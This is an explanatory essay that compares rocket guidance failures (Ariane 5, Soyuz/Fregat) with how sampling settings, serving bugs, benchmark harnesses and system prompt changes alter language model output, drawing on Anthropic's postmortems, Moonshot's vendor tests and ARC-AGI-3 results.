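Ariane 5 carried two inertial units, one active and one on standby, and the main computer switched to the standby if it detected a failure in the active unit. This is good protection against random faults. If each unit independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, both would fail on an average of one flight in a million.

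If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that engineers specify the wrong azimuth, giving the same value to a second unit does not reduce that risk. In January 2018, neither unit had failed, so nothing triggered a switch between them, and switching would not have changed the heading. Comparing their readings would not have revealed the error either, because both units were measuring from the same wrong direction.

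Ariane 5's first flight, in June 1996, had already shown this weakness. The standby unit shut down about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, when a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity became too large for the software. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket broke up within seconds. The official inquiry report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996), criticized a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Duplicated equipment did not protect against the software fault in 1996 or the data fault in 2018.

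A second team could have guarded against a wrong azimuth by working out the value from the mission's requirements, much as Boeing recalculated the Shuttle's OMS mass for STS-130. The units could find north by sensing the Earth's rotation, but this probably gave no protection. The azimuth appears to have been a direction that engineers chose, so a unit could have found north correctly and still used the wrong reference.

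### What the inquiry found

The day after the launch, Arianespace asked ESA for an independent inquiry. ESA's inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, chaired it, and NASA took part because it planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope on an Ariane 5. On 22 February, the commission blamed an incorrect value in the specifications for the inertial units. The standard quality checks had missed the error.

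Lachaud had told the Assembly that staff had checked the flight program only once instead of the usual twice, and he suspected that job cuts had played a part. Vidal replied that the procedures had been strictly identical to those for earlier launches. The published findings fit Vidal's answer better, but if the team followed its normal procedure, that procedure could not reliably catch an exception to the usual 90 degrees.

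The team ran a simulation before each launch, but ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) acknowledges that the simulator could not verify a few parameters "because of their nature". The alignment azimuth was presumably one of them. If a simulator generates the inertial units' readings from the direction the flight program expects, the test never uses the real alignment value. Lions and colleagues had found that the main system tests before the 1996 flight used software in place of the real units. They recommended using as much real equipment as possible and running complete simulations before every mission.

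The 2018 commission recommended better preparation and checking of launch documents, more consistency checks, and end-to-end verification of mission-specific parameters. Arianespace said it had applied the recommendations immediately, in time for the next Ariane 5 launch, and the inspector general was to monitor the work. The consistency checks seem the most direct remedy. The flight program evidently used 70 degrees, since the rocket would otherwise have stayed on course. Comparing the program with the units' specification should therefore have revealed the incorrect value of 90 degrees.

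### How a correct angle led to a wrong turn

Two months earlier, on 28 November 2017, Russia had lost the Meteor-M 2-1 weather satellite and 18 smaller satellites. They were on a Soyuz-2.1b rocket, whose Fregat upper stage was meant to carry them to their final orbits. The Fregat had flown more than 60 times from other sites, but this was its first flight from the new Vostochny Cosmodrome in Russia's Far East.

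RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz fails to deliver 19 satellites from Vostochny* gives the most detailed account of the failure. The Soyuz and the Fregat had separate guidance systems, each with its own gyroscopic platform, and their reference axes differed by 10 degrees. Soyuz rockets roll after liftoff to line up with their course. At the older sites, they rolled at most 140 degrees in either direction. The pad at Vostochny was aligned differently, and this flight needed a roll of about 174 degrees. The 10-degree difference between the axes brought the Fregat's angle to 184 degrees.

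Each platform then returned to zero by the shortest route:

| | Soyuz | Fregat |
|---|---|---|
| Starting angle, degrees | 174 | 184 |
| Shortest route to zero | Back 174 | Forward 176 |
| Angle registered at the end | 0 | 360 |
| Correction still needed | None | None |
| Correction the software calculated | None | A full turn |

An angle of 360 degrees is the same direction as 0, so the Fregat's platform was in the right position, but the software treated 360 as an error. After the Fregat separated from the Soyuz, its computer fired the thrusters to turn the stage about one degree a second. The Fregat had turned nearly 60 degrees when its main engine started on schedule and pushed it in the wrong direction. It fell into the Atlantic with all 19 satellites. Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* adds that the turn drove some of the gyroscopes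 against a stop, so the stage lost track of its orientation. Programmers can usually avoid this kind of bug by subtracting whole turns from an angle before using it.

### The dispute over the cause

Russian officials gave two explanations. The national space agency, Roscosmos, presented the first on 12 December. According to Glavkosmos' *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS* (2017), the agency's commission found a hidden problem in an algorithm that had worked for many years. It appeared because this was the first flight with that combination of launch pad parameters and azimuths for the rocket and upper stage. The commission reported no errors in the flight software, so the code presumably followed the algorithm as designed.

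Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, gave the second explanation on television on 27 December. "The rocket was really programmed as if it was taking off from Baikonur," he said, referring to Russia's main launch site, in Kazakhstan (Osborn, 2018, *Russia says satellite launch failure due to programming error*). Roscosmos rejected the claim the next day, according to *Failed space launches haunt Russia; Kremlin eyes probe* (Isachenkov, 2017).

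The evidence for the algorithm is considerably better. The commission had the telemetry, and Alexander Ivanov, the first deputy head of Roscosmos, said all its members agreed. Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny caused by upper stage algorithm* quotes him as saying the critical angle of 180 degrees could not occur at the other sites, which explains why the earlier Fregat flights had not revealed the problem. His statement matches the RussianSpaceWeb account, which otherwise relies heavily on unnamed sources and forum posts. Rogozin offered no comparable detail. The Soyuz had delivered the Fregat to its intended point, which would be surprising if the whole rocket had been using Baikonur's coordinates.

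Both sides had reasons to shape the story, since blaming an old algorithm was convenient for Roscosmos and Rogozin was accusing the agency of bad management. The two explanations may also be more similar than they sound. Industry sources had told RussianSpaceWeb on 29 November that the Fregat lacked the correct settings for Vostochny, and Rogozin may have been repeating a simplified version of this.

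Roscosmos's explanation, even if correct, did not excuse the people who prepared the flight. Vadim Lukashevich, an independent expert quoted in *Russian space agency blames satellite loss on programming error* (2017), objected that the agency was blaming the algorithm's creators instead of those who had failed to check it under the new conditions. Roscosmos later conceded part of this, admitting that officials had paid too little attention to guidance problems specific to Vostochny and had coordinated their work poorly, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russian official blames Nov. 28 launch failure on botched software programming*.

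### Why the files would have matched

The Ariane 5 azimuth was a specification error, because the wrong value was already in the document people worked from. It also resembled a default value, since 90 degrees was correct for most missions. A bit-for-bit comparison between the specification and the units would have found 90 in both, and two separate builds like the Shuttle's would also have matched.

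On the better-supported account, the Fregat's angle was an untested value, but the data were correct, so comparing copies would have shown no difference. If Rogozin was right, a comparison would have helped only if someone had loaded a Baikonur file in place of an approved Vostochny one.

Finding the Fregat's fault before launch required running its control software with Vostochny's angles and a realistic model of the gyroscopic platform. Ivanov said that existing simulation methods could not have detected the error. That is more a criticism of the methods than a defence of the launch, especially since RussianSpaceWeb reports that specialists at the Fregat's manufacturer had identified the likely cause within a day. Even a successful launch might not have revealed the bug, since the commission believed that the same rocket and payload could have reached orbit from Vostochny in summer, or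 with different drop zones for the spent stages.

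## How sampling and serving settings change what fixed weights do

A rocket's steering routine gives the same angle whenever it receives the same time and the same table. A language model's answer is less predictable, because the software around the weights helps to produce it and usually includes a random draw. The model writes one token at a time, in a loop:

1. The serving software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message into one sequence of tokens.
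2. The model uses its weights to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more.
3. The sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token.
4. The software adds that token to the sequence and goes back to step 2, until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

An operator can therefore change the answer in two ways without changing the weights. A new system prompt changes the model's input, and so changes the scores. New sampling settings change only how the software draws from the scores. The effect of either change can grow as the answer continues, because each token drawn becomes part of the model's input.

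### Temperature and a misplaced decimal point

Temperature is the number *T* in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
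|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ) / *T*). For scores one point apart, the ratio is about 2.7 at a temperature of 1, about 22,000 at 0.1 and only 1.1 at 10. The most likely token stays the most likely at every temperature, but its lead changes enormously. At 0.1, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. At 10, it chooses almost at random, and with a full vocabulary that produces gibberish, since most tokens don't fit any given sentence. (A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software normally treats it as an instruction to take the highest score.)

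An operator who types a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1 is off by a factor of ten, as the Titan IV engineer was. The mistake cuts the second token's probability by a factor of about 5,400. A range check with limits of 0 and 10 would accept all three temperatures in the table. An upper limit of 2 would reject 10 but still accept 0.1, which is a sensible setting for some jobs, such as copying dates out of a document.

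### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Two other sampling settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* keeps the *k* most probable tokens. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

In the example, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps the first two tokens, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 10, the first two add up to only 0.70, so the same top-p keeps all three. If someone types 0.09 for top-p, the software keeps only the first token at either temperature, so temperature has no effect. An operator who tests one setting alone may therefore learn little about how it will behave when the other changes.

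### Formatting and rounding

Few users know about the *chat template*, the pattern the serving software uses to join messages into one sequence, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Models learn a particular pattern in training, so if the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Numerical precision is how many digits the computer keeps for each number. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, while the 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven. The loss is usually harmless, but it can cause trouble when different parts of a program use different formats. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.3009. One step finds this maximum in 32 bits and sets it as the cutoff for keeping a token. The next step works in 16 bits, which rounds the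 same probability to 0.3008. The most likely token now falls just below the cutoff, so the software discards it.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic had a similar fault. It runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own optimized code. In August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traces the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. Anthropic also says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

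From 5 August, the first bug sent some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming feature, a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) The bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers increased the share. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Each server had a configuration that suited some requests, so the fault resembled loading one mission's table for another mission.

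About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests misrouted was much smaller, but each person sends many messages. Even at a steady 0.8 percent, with every message routed independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouting. The routing was "sticky", so a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. Some users therefore got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

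The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimization meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The bug affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic it affected.

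The third bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the cause to mismatched precision. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to fp32 for speed. Different steps of the calculation could therefore give different tokens the highest probability.

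On August 25 or 26, 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates), the engineers deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary but had been hiding a different bug. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the software used an approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had still been useful, unlike the filter that the Titan's engineers kept.

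The top-k bug was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Opus 3 were consistent with it. Engineers could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but they reversed the change there as well.

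Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The fix slightly changed which tokens near the top-p threshold the software keeps, so the same top-p setting, such as 0.99, had a slightly different effect before and after it. Anthropic warned that a few users might need to adjust their top-p values.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it tried each change on a small group of users before a wider release, but none of this caught the degradation that people were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not spoil the final answer that a benchmark scores. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The bugs also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms,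 and nobody had a clear way to connect the complaints with particular changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect the load balancing change, because such changes were routine.

Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. For illustration, suppose Sonnet 4 answered 80 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, its overall score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. The benchmark would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the usual chance variation.

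Testing each group of servers separately would have been far more efficient, because the fault was large for the people it affected and looked small only in the average. With the same figures, 100 questions per group would usually have been enough to reveal a gap of 20 points.

Anthropic's remedies address part of this. It has developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on live production systems, which could catch a routing error. It also added a test for unexpected characters. That should stop Thai characters from appearing in English answers again, but the test is a kind of range check and would not catch a wrong English word.

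### The same weights from different companies

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so outsiders can't easily separate a change in the servers from a change in the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies run them and sell access. Because all these companies start with the same weights, comparing them is a natural experiment in how serving affects a model. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test of how faithfully providers reproduce the model. Moonshot launched it because customers tend to choose a provider for speed and price and may overlook subtler differences in accuracy.

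The test focuses on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to look up the weather. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents an adapted version, in which the tester sends Moonshot's set of conversations to a provider and compares the responses with a stored baseline from the official service. The two most important measures are *schema accuracy*, the share of tool calls with the required fields in the required format, and *trigger similarity*, the extent to which the provider's model and the official one call tools on the same requests.

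Trigger similarity uses the F1 score. The score is twice the number of requests on which both services call a tool, divided by the number on which the first service calls one plus the number on which the second does. If each service calls a tool on 100 requests and 73 of these are the same, the score is 2 × 73 / 200, or 73 percent. Comparing only the two totals would miss the difference, because both are 100.

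The results below are from Moonshot's round of 15 November 2025, which tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering:

| Service | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's standard service | 1,958 | 1,958 |
| Moonshot's Turbo service | 1,984 | 1,984 |
| Fireworks, an outside provider | 1,703 | 1,703 |

All of Fireworks' tool calls were correctly formatted, so outside hosting evidently need not damage them. But the model called tools 13 percent less often on Fireworks than on Moonshot's standard service. Moonshot's own two services differed by only about 1 percent, so the gap is probably not due to chance. Fewer calls are not necessarily worse, because a model can also call a tool when it doesn't need one, and the baseline is Moonshot's own service rather than an ideal response.

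Moonshot ran this test at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is unavoidable. It lists the trigger similarity for its own Turbo service only as at least 73 percent. Two of Moonshot's own deployments can therefore make almost the same number of calls but differ on which requests trigger them. Anyone testing a provider has to allow for this much variation before calling a deployment faulty.

Other deployments did much worse. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes running an earlier Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. On the same kind of test, Moonshot's standard service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 responses with no formatting errors. The developer hoped to match this but called the first results on vLLM "broken". Since the developer had downloaded the published weights, the fault presumably lay in how the software formatted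 the requests, ran the model or read its output.

Moonshot later broadened the tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a successor in which each test is aimed at a likely fault in serving:

- Questions about varied images test whether the provider prepares pictures correctly for the model.
- Hard mathematics problems with very long answers expose errors in the cache that stores intermediate results. They also expose damage from *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Short benchmarks can hide both.
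- The original tool-call test remains, because one bad call can throw off all the later steps of a long task.
- A programming benchmark covers the whole process, although Moonshot has not released this part.

Quantization is a borderline case between changing the weights and changing a setting. It rounds the weights, but a provider may still sell the model under the same name.

Moonshot also planned to give providers early access to new models so they could test their systems before release, to work with serving-software developers on the underlying bugs, and to keep a public leaderboard. Moonshot competes with the providers it tests, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The method is still fairly trustworthy because Moonshot published the tool-call test, and a provider that doubts its score can rerun the test.

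### How far a harness can move a score

The largest measured effects come from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI has to learn to play without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models by comparing the number of actions they need with the number people need. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately simple and is the same for every company's model.

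In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with this harness. OpenAI's engineers looked at the game logs and found two settings that had lowered the score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as much output, when the engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the software summarizes old material.

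OpenAI argued that its customers use these settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because customers want to know how well the product works, while researchers comparing models want to hold everything else constant.

A more elaborate harness raised the same model's score much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it had seen and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35 percent on the public games. The comparison with 13.3 percent somewhat favors the harness, because the team used a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better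 result. Still, the reruns are unlikely to explain most of the 82-point gain.

ARC Prize later began to report scores from two harnesses. Its "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, percent | Provider Adapter, percent |
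|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points on the standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter, where the highest setting did not give the best result. The small effect with the adapter is partly a ceiling effect, since a score of 97 percent has little room to rise. Still, someone who had tested only with the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters, which is wrong for the standard harness. Low effort also did much worse than none on the standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and with only one score for each setting, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was chance.

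The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that the number describes a combination of model and software, but its title goes too far. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, so the new weights probably account for much of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent.

The gap remained in the next release. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent, but in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, GPT-6.2 is ahead of it by 100 to 97.72.

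That list does not show which harness produced each score, although the figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter results. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 in July to 62.7 percent for GPT-6 in September. The list has 7.78 and 99.95 percent for the same two models, a difference of 92 points in under two months.

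## Claude Code in 2026: three changes with no change to the weights

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

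| Change | In effect | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Chosen setting |
| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Bug in the code |
| System prompt instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Chosen setting |

The effort level and the instruction reached users as Anthropic intended, so comparing the live settings with the approved ones would have shown nothing wrong. The engineers' plan for clearing old reasoning was defensible, but their code did something else.

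### Medium effort by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort by default. The model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium effort the default on 4 March and explained the change in a message inside the program.

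The effort setting influences how long Claude reasons, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic's blog). At a lower setting, Claude might therefore start editing a program before it has read enough of it.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the effort setting more visible with startup notices and an on-screen selector, but most people kept the default of medium. Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April, and later gave Opus 4.7 a still higher default, "xhigh".

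The team had seen this loss of quality in tests before release and had decided that the extra speed was worth it. An average score can understate such a loss for people with difficult work. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) compared one model at low, medium and high effort on a coding task with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and only the time differed. If a test suite contained many tasks that easy, its average would differ little between effort levels, even if results on the hardest tasks were much worse. Anthropic does not describe the mix of tasks it used.

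### Reasoning lost on every turn

Anthropic's servers cache their work on a conversation, so they normally process only the latest part when a new message arrives. After about an hour without activity, they discard the cached work and have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. In a session with 900,000 tokens, an extreme case given by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, the first message after such a break would use up a significant share of the user's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

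Since the servers had to start over anyway, the engineers decided to shorten the conversation at that point by removing Claude's older reasoning. The change went out on 26 March. It should have removed the reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug repeated the removal on every later turn. Suppose each turn produces one block of reasoning, and a user takes a two-hour break after turn 10:

| Turn | Earlier reasoning Claude should have had | Earlier reasoning it had |
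|---|---|---|
| 11 | Turn 10 | Turn 10 |
| 12 | Turns 10 and 11 | Turn 11 |
| 13 | Turns 10 to 12 | Turn 12 |
| 20 | Turns 10 to 19 | Turn 19 |

Claude could still see its edits, but fewer and fewer of its reasons for making them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning from the current turn. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. OpenAI's model had a similar handicap on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness.

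The change was meant to save tokens, but the repeated removals also kept altering the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached version. This probably wasted tokens, and Anthropic believes it is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", were ordinary for some people. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in new ones. On the forum Hacker News, the user 6keZbCECT2uB also described leaving sessions for hours or days and expecting to resume with the full context.

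A test could have reproduced this without waiting an hour by changing the recorded time of the last message and then continuing for several turns. It would have needed more than one turn because the first turn after the break worked as designed.

### The 25-word limit

Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which Anthropic says made it smarter on hard problems but also produced more output tokens. To reduce the extra text, Anthropic used training, changes to the display and a new line in the system prompt: "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words." The prompt also limited final answers to 100 words, with an exception for tasks that required more detail that did not apply to the 25-word limit.

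Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no loss of quality. The instruction shipped with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran more *ablations*, removing individual lines from the prompt and measuring the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

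Anthropic does not explain how a word limit made the code worse, except to say that it did so in combination with other prompt changes. One plausible reason is that Claude's notes on what it has just found in a file may help it several steps later, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for them.

The 3 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many evaluations the engineers ran or how many tasks each contained. With enough evaluations, one is likely to show a drop by chance, although a chance drop in both models is less likely. Small losses are also hard to detect. If a model solves about 80 percent of its tasks, each version would need to be tested on about 1,400 tasks before a 3-point drop was twice the usual chance variation. The original tests may therefore have been too small as well as too narrow. Withdrawing the line was still sensible because doing so had little downside.

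Anthropic wrote the instruction for Opus 4.7 but also sent it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose users got worse results even though the models had not changed. People who switched to Opus 4.7 on the first day received new weights and a new prompt at once, so they could not easily tell which caused a bad answer.

### Why the causes took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but they did not fit a single cause. Users who had manually selected high effort avoided the first change, and users who never left a session idle avoided the second. Both changes were in effect from 26 March to 7 April. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three was in effect, at least for users who had installed the update. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, during that gap.

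Complaints about declining quality are also common. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. Anthropic says it could not at first tell the new reports from normal variation in feedback, even though server faults had caused real problems with Claude the previous summer.

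At first, neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features, so their experience was little evidence of how the public version behaved, much as the Titan IV's testers, who used default constants, learned nothing about the load tape. Two unrelated experiments made the clearing bug even harder to find. One affected message queues on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

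The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group. On 2 April, she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading files before it acted to editing first, as one might expect from lower effort and lost reasoning.

Laurenzo's dates fit the three changes less well. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*, her analysis put the start of the decline in February, before any of them. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that a setting dated 12 February hid the reasoning from view without reducing it. If he was right, either the early decline had another cause, such as the release of Opus 4.6 that month, or her estimate of how much Claude was reasoning was inaccurate.

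### Criticism of Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's communication than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, noted that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. He welcomed its detail but wanted companies to acknowledge a problem while they are still investigating it. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains said developers otherwise have to guess whether the fault is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

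In its summary, LeadDev accuses Anthropic of having "silently degraded" Claude Code. That is unfair as a description of the effort change, which Anthropic announced in the program, but users had no comparable chance to see that a bug was deleting Claude's reasoning.

A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and was using latency as an excuse. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, but it also told Fortune that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". Its published account mentions reducing users' costs as well as latency. That motive is hard to separate from cutting Anthropic's own costs, because on a fixed-price subscription the tokens a user saves are also computing that Anthropic doesn't have to provide.

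A second commenter objected to changing the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. This is a good point, since a coding tool's score depends on its prompt as well as its model. In response, Anthropic opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, but by July it still had not published Claude Code's prompts.

Reddit users raised a problem that Anthropic's account doesn't cover. Claude Code sometimes sends part of a job to Haiku, a cheaper model, and users can see this only in detailed logs. Haiku has different weights, so the name of the main model doesn't fully describe what a customer is using.

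### What became of the promised controls

Anthropic promised several new controls. The best evidence about them comes from Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, a public interview in July with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. The table compares the promises with what the two said:

| Promise in April | Practice described in July |
|---|---|
| Evaluate every system prompt change on each model | Internal and external evaluations guard against lost quality |
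| Make prompt changes easier to review and audit | A designated owner must approve them |
| Restrict model-specific instructions to the right model | Different models have different system prompts |
| Have more staff use the exact public version | Staff get new features before the public, with no figures on who uses which version |
| Use trial periods and gradual rollouts for risky changes | Staff and some early customers try new features first |
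| Improve automated code review | Code changes that caused incidents go into the review tool's test set |

The team seems to have kept its promises on prompts, at least in large part. Separate prompts would have kept an instruction meant for Opus 4.7 from reaching the older models. The evidence that the team kept its promise on the public version is weaker, since trying features on staff first requires some of them to run a different version from customers.

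It is less clear whether the controls work. Asked if the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team was adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue, but she said the coverage was incomplete. Neither she nor Shihipar said how many prompt changes the evaluations had stopped, which would be better evidence than a description of the process.

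The team had also cut the system prompt for its newest models by 80 percent. Wu said that some of the old instructions were right only about 90 percent of the time. One told Claude to always verify changes to a user interface, even when the user just wanted a few words corrected quickly. The 25-word limit had the same weakness, which a reviewer could have found by asking when Claude would need more words.

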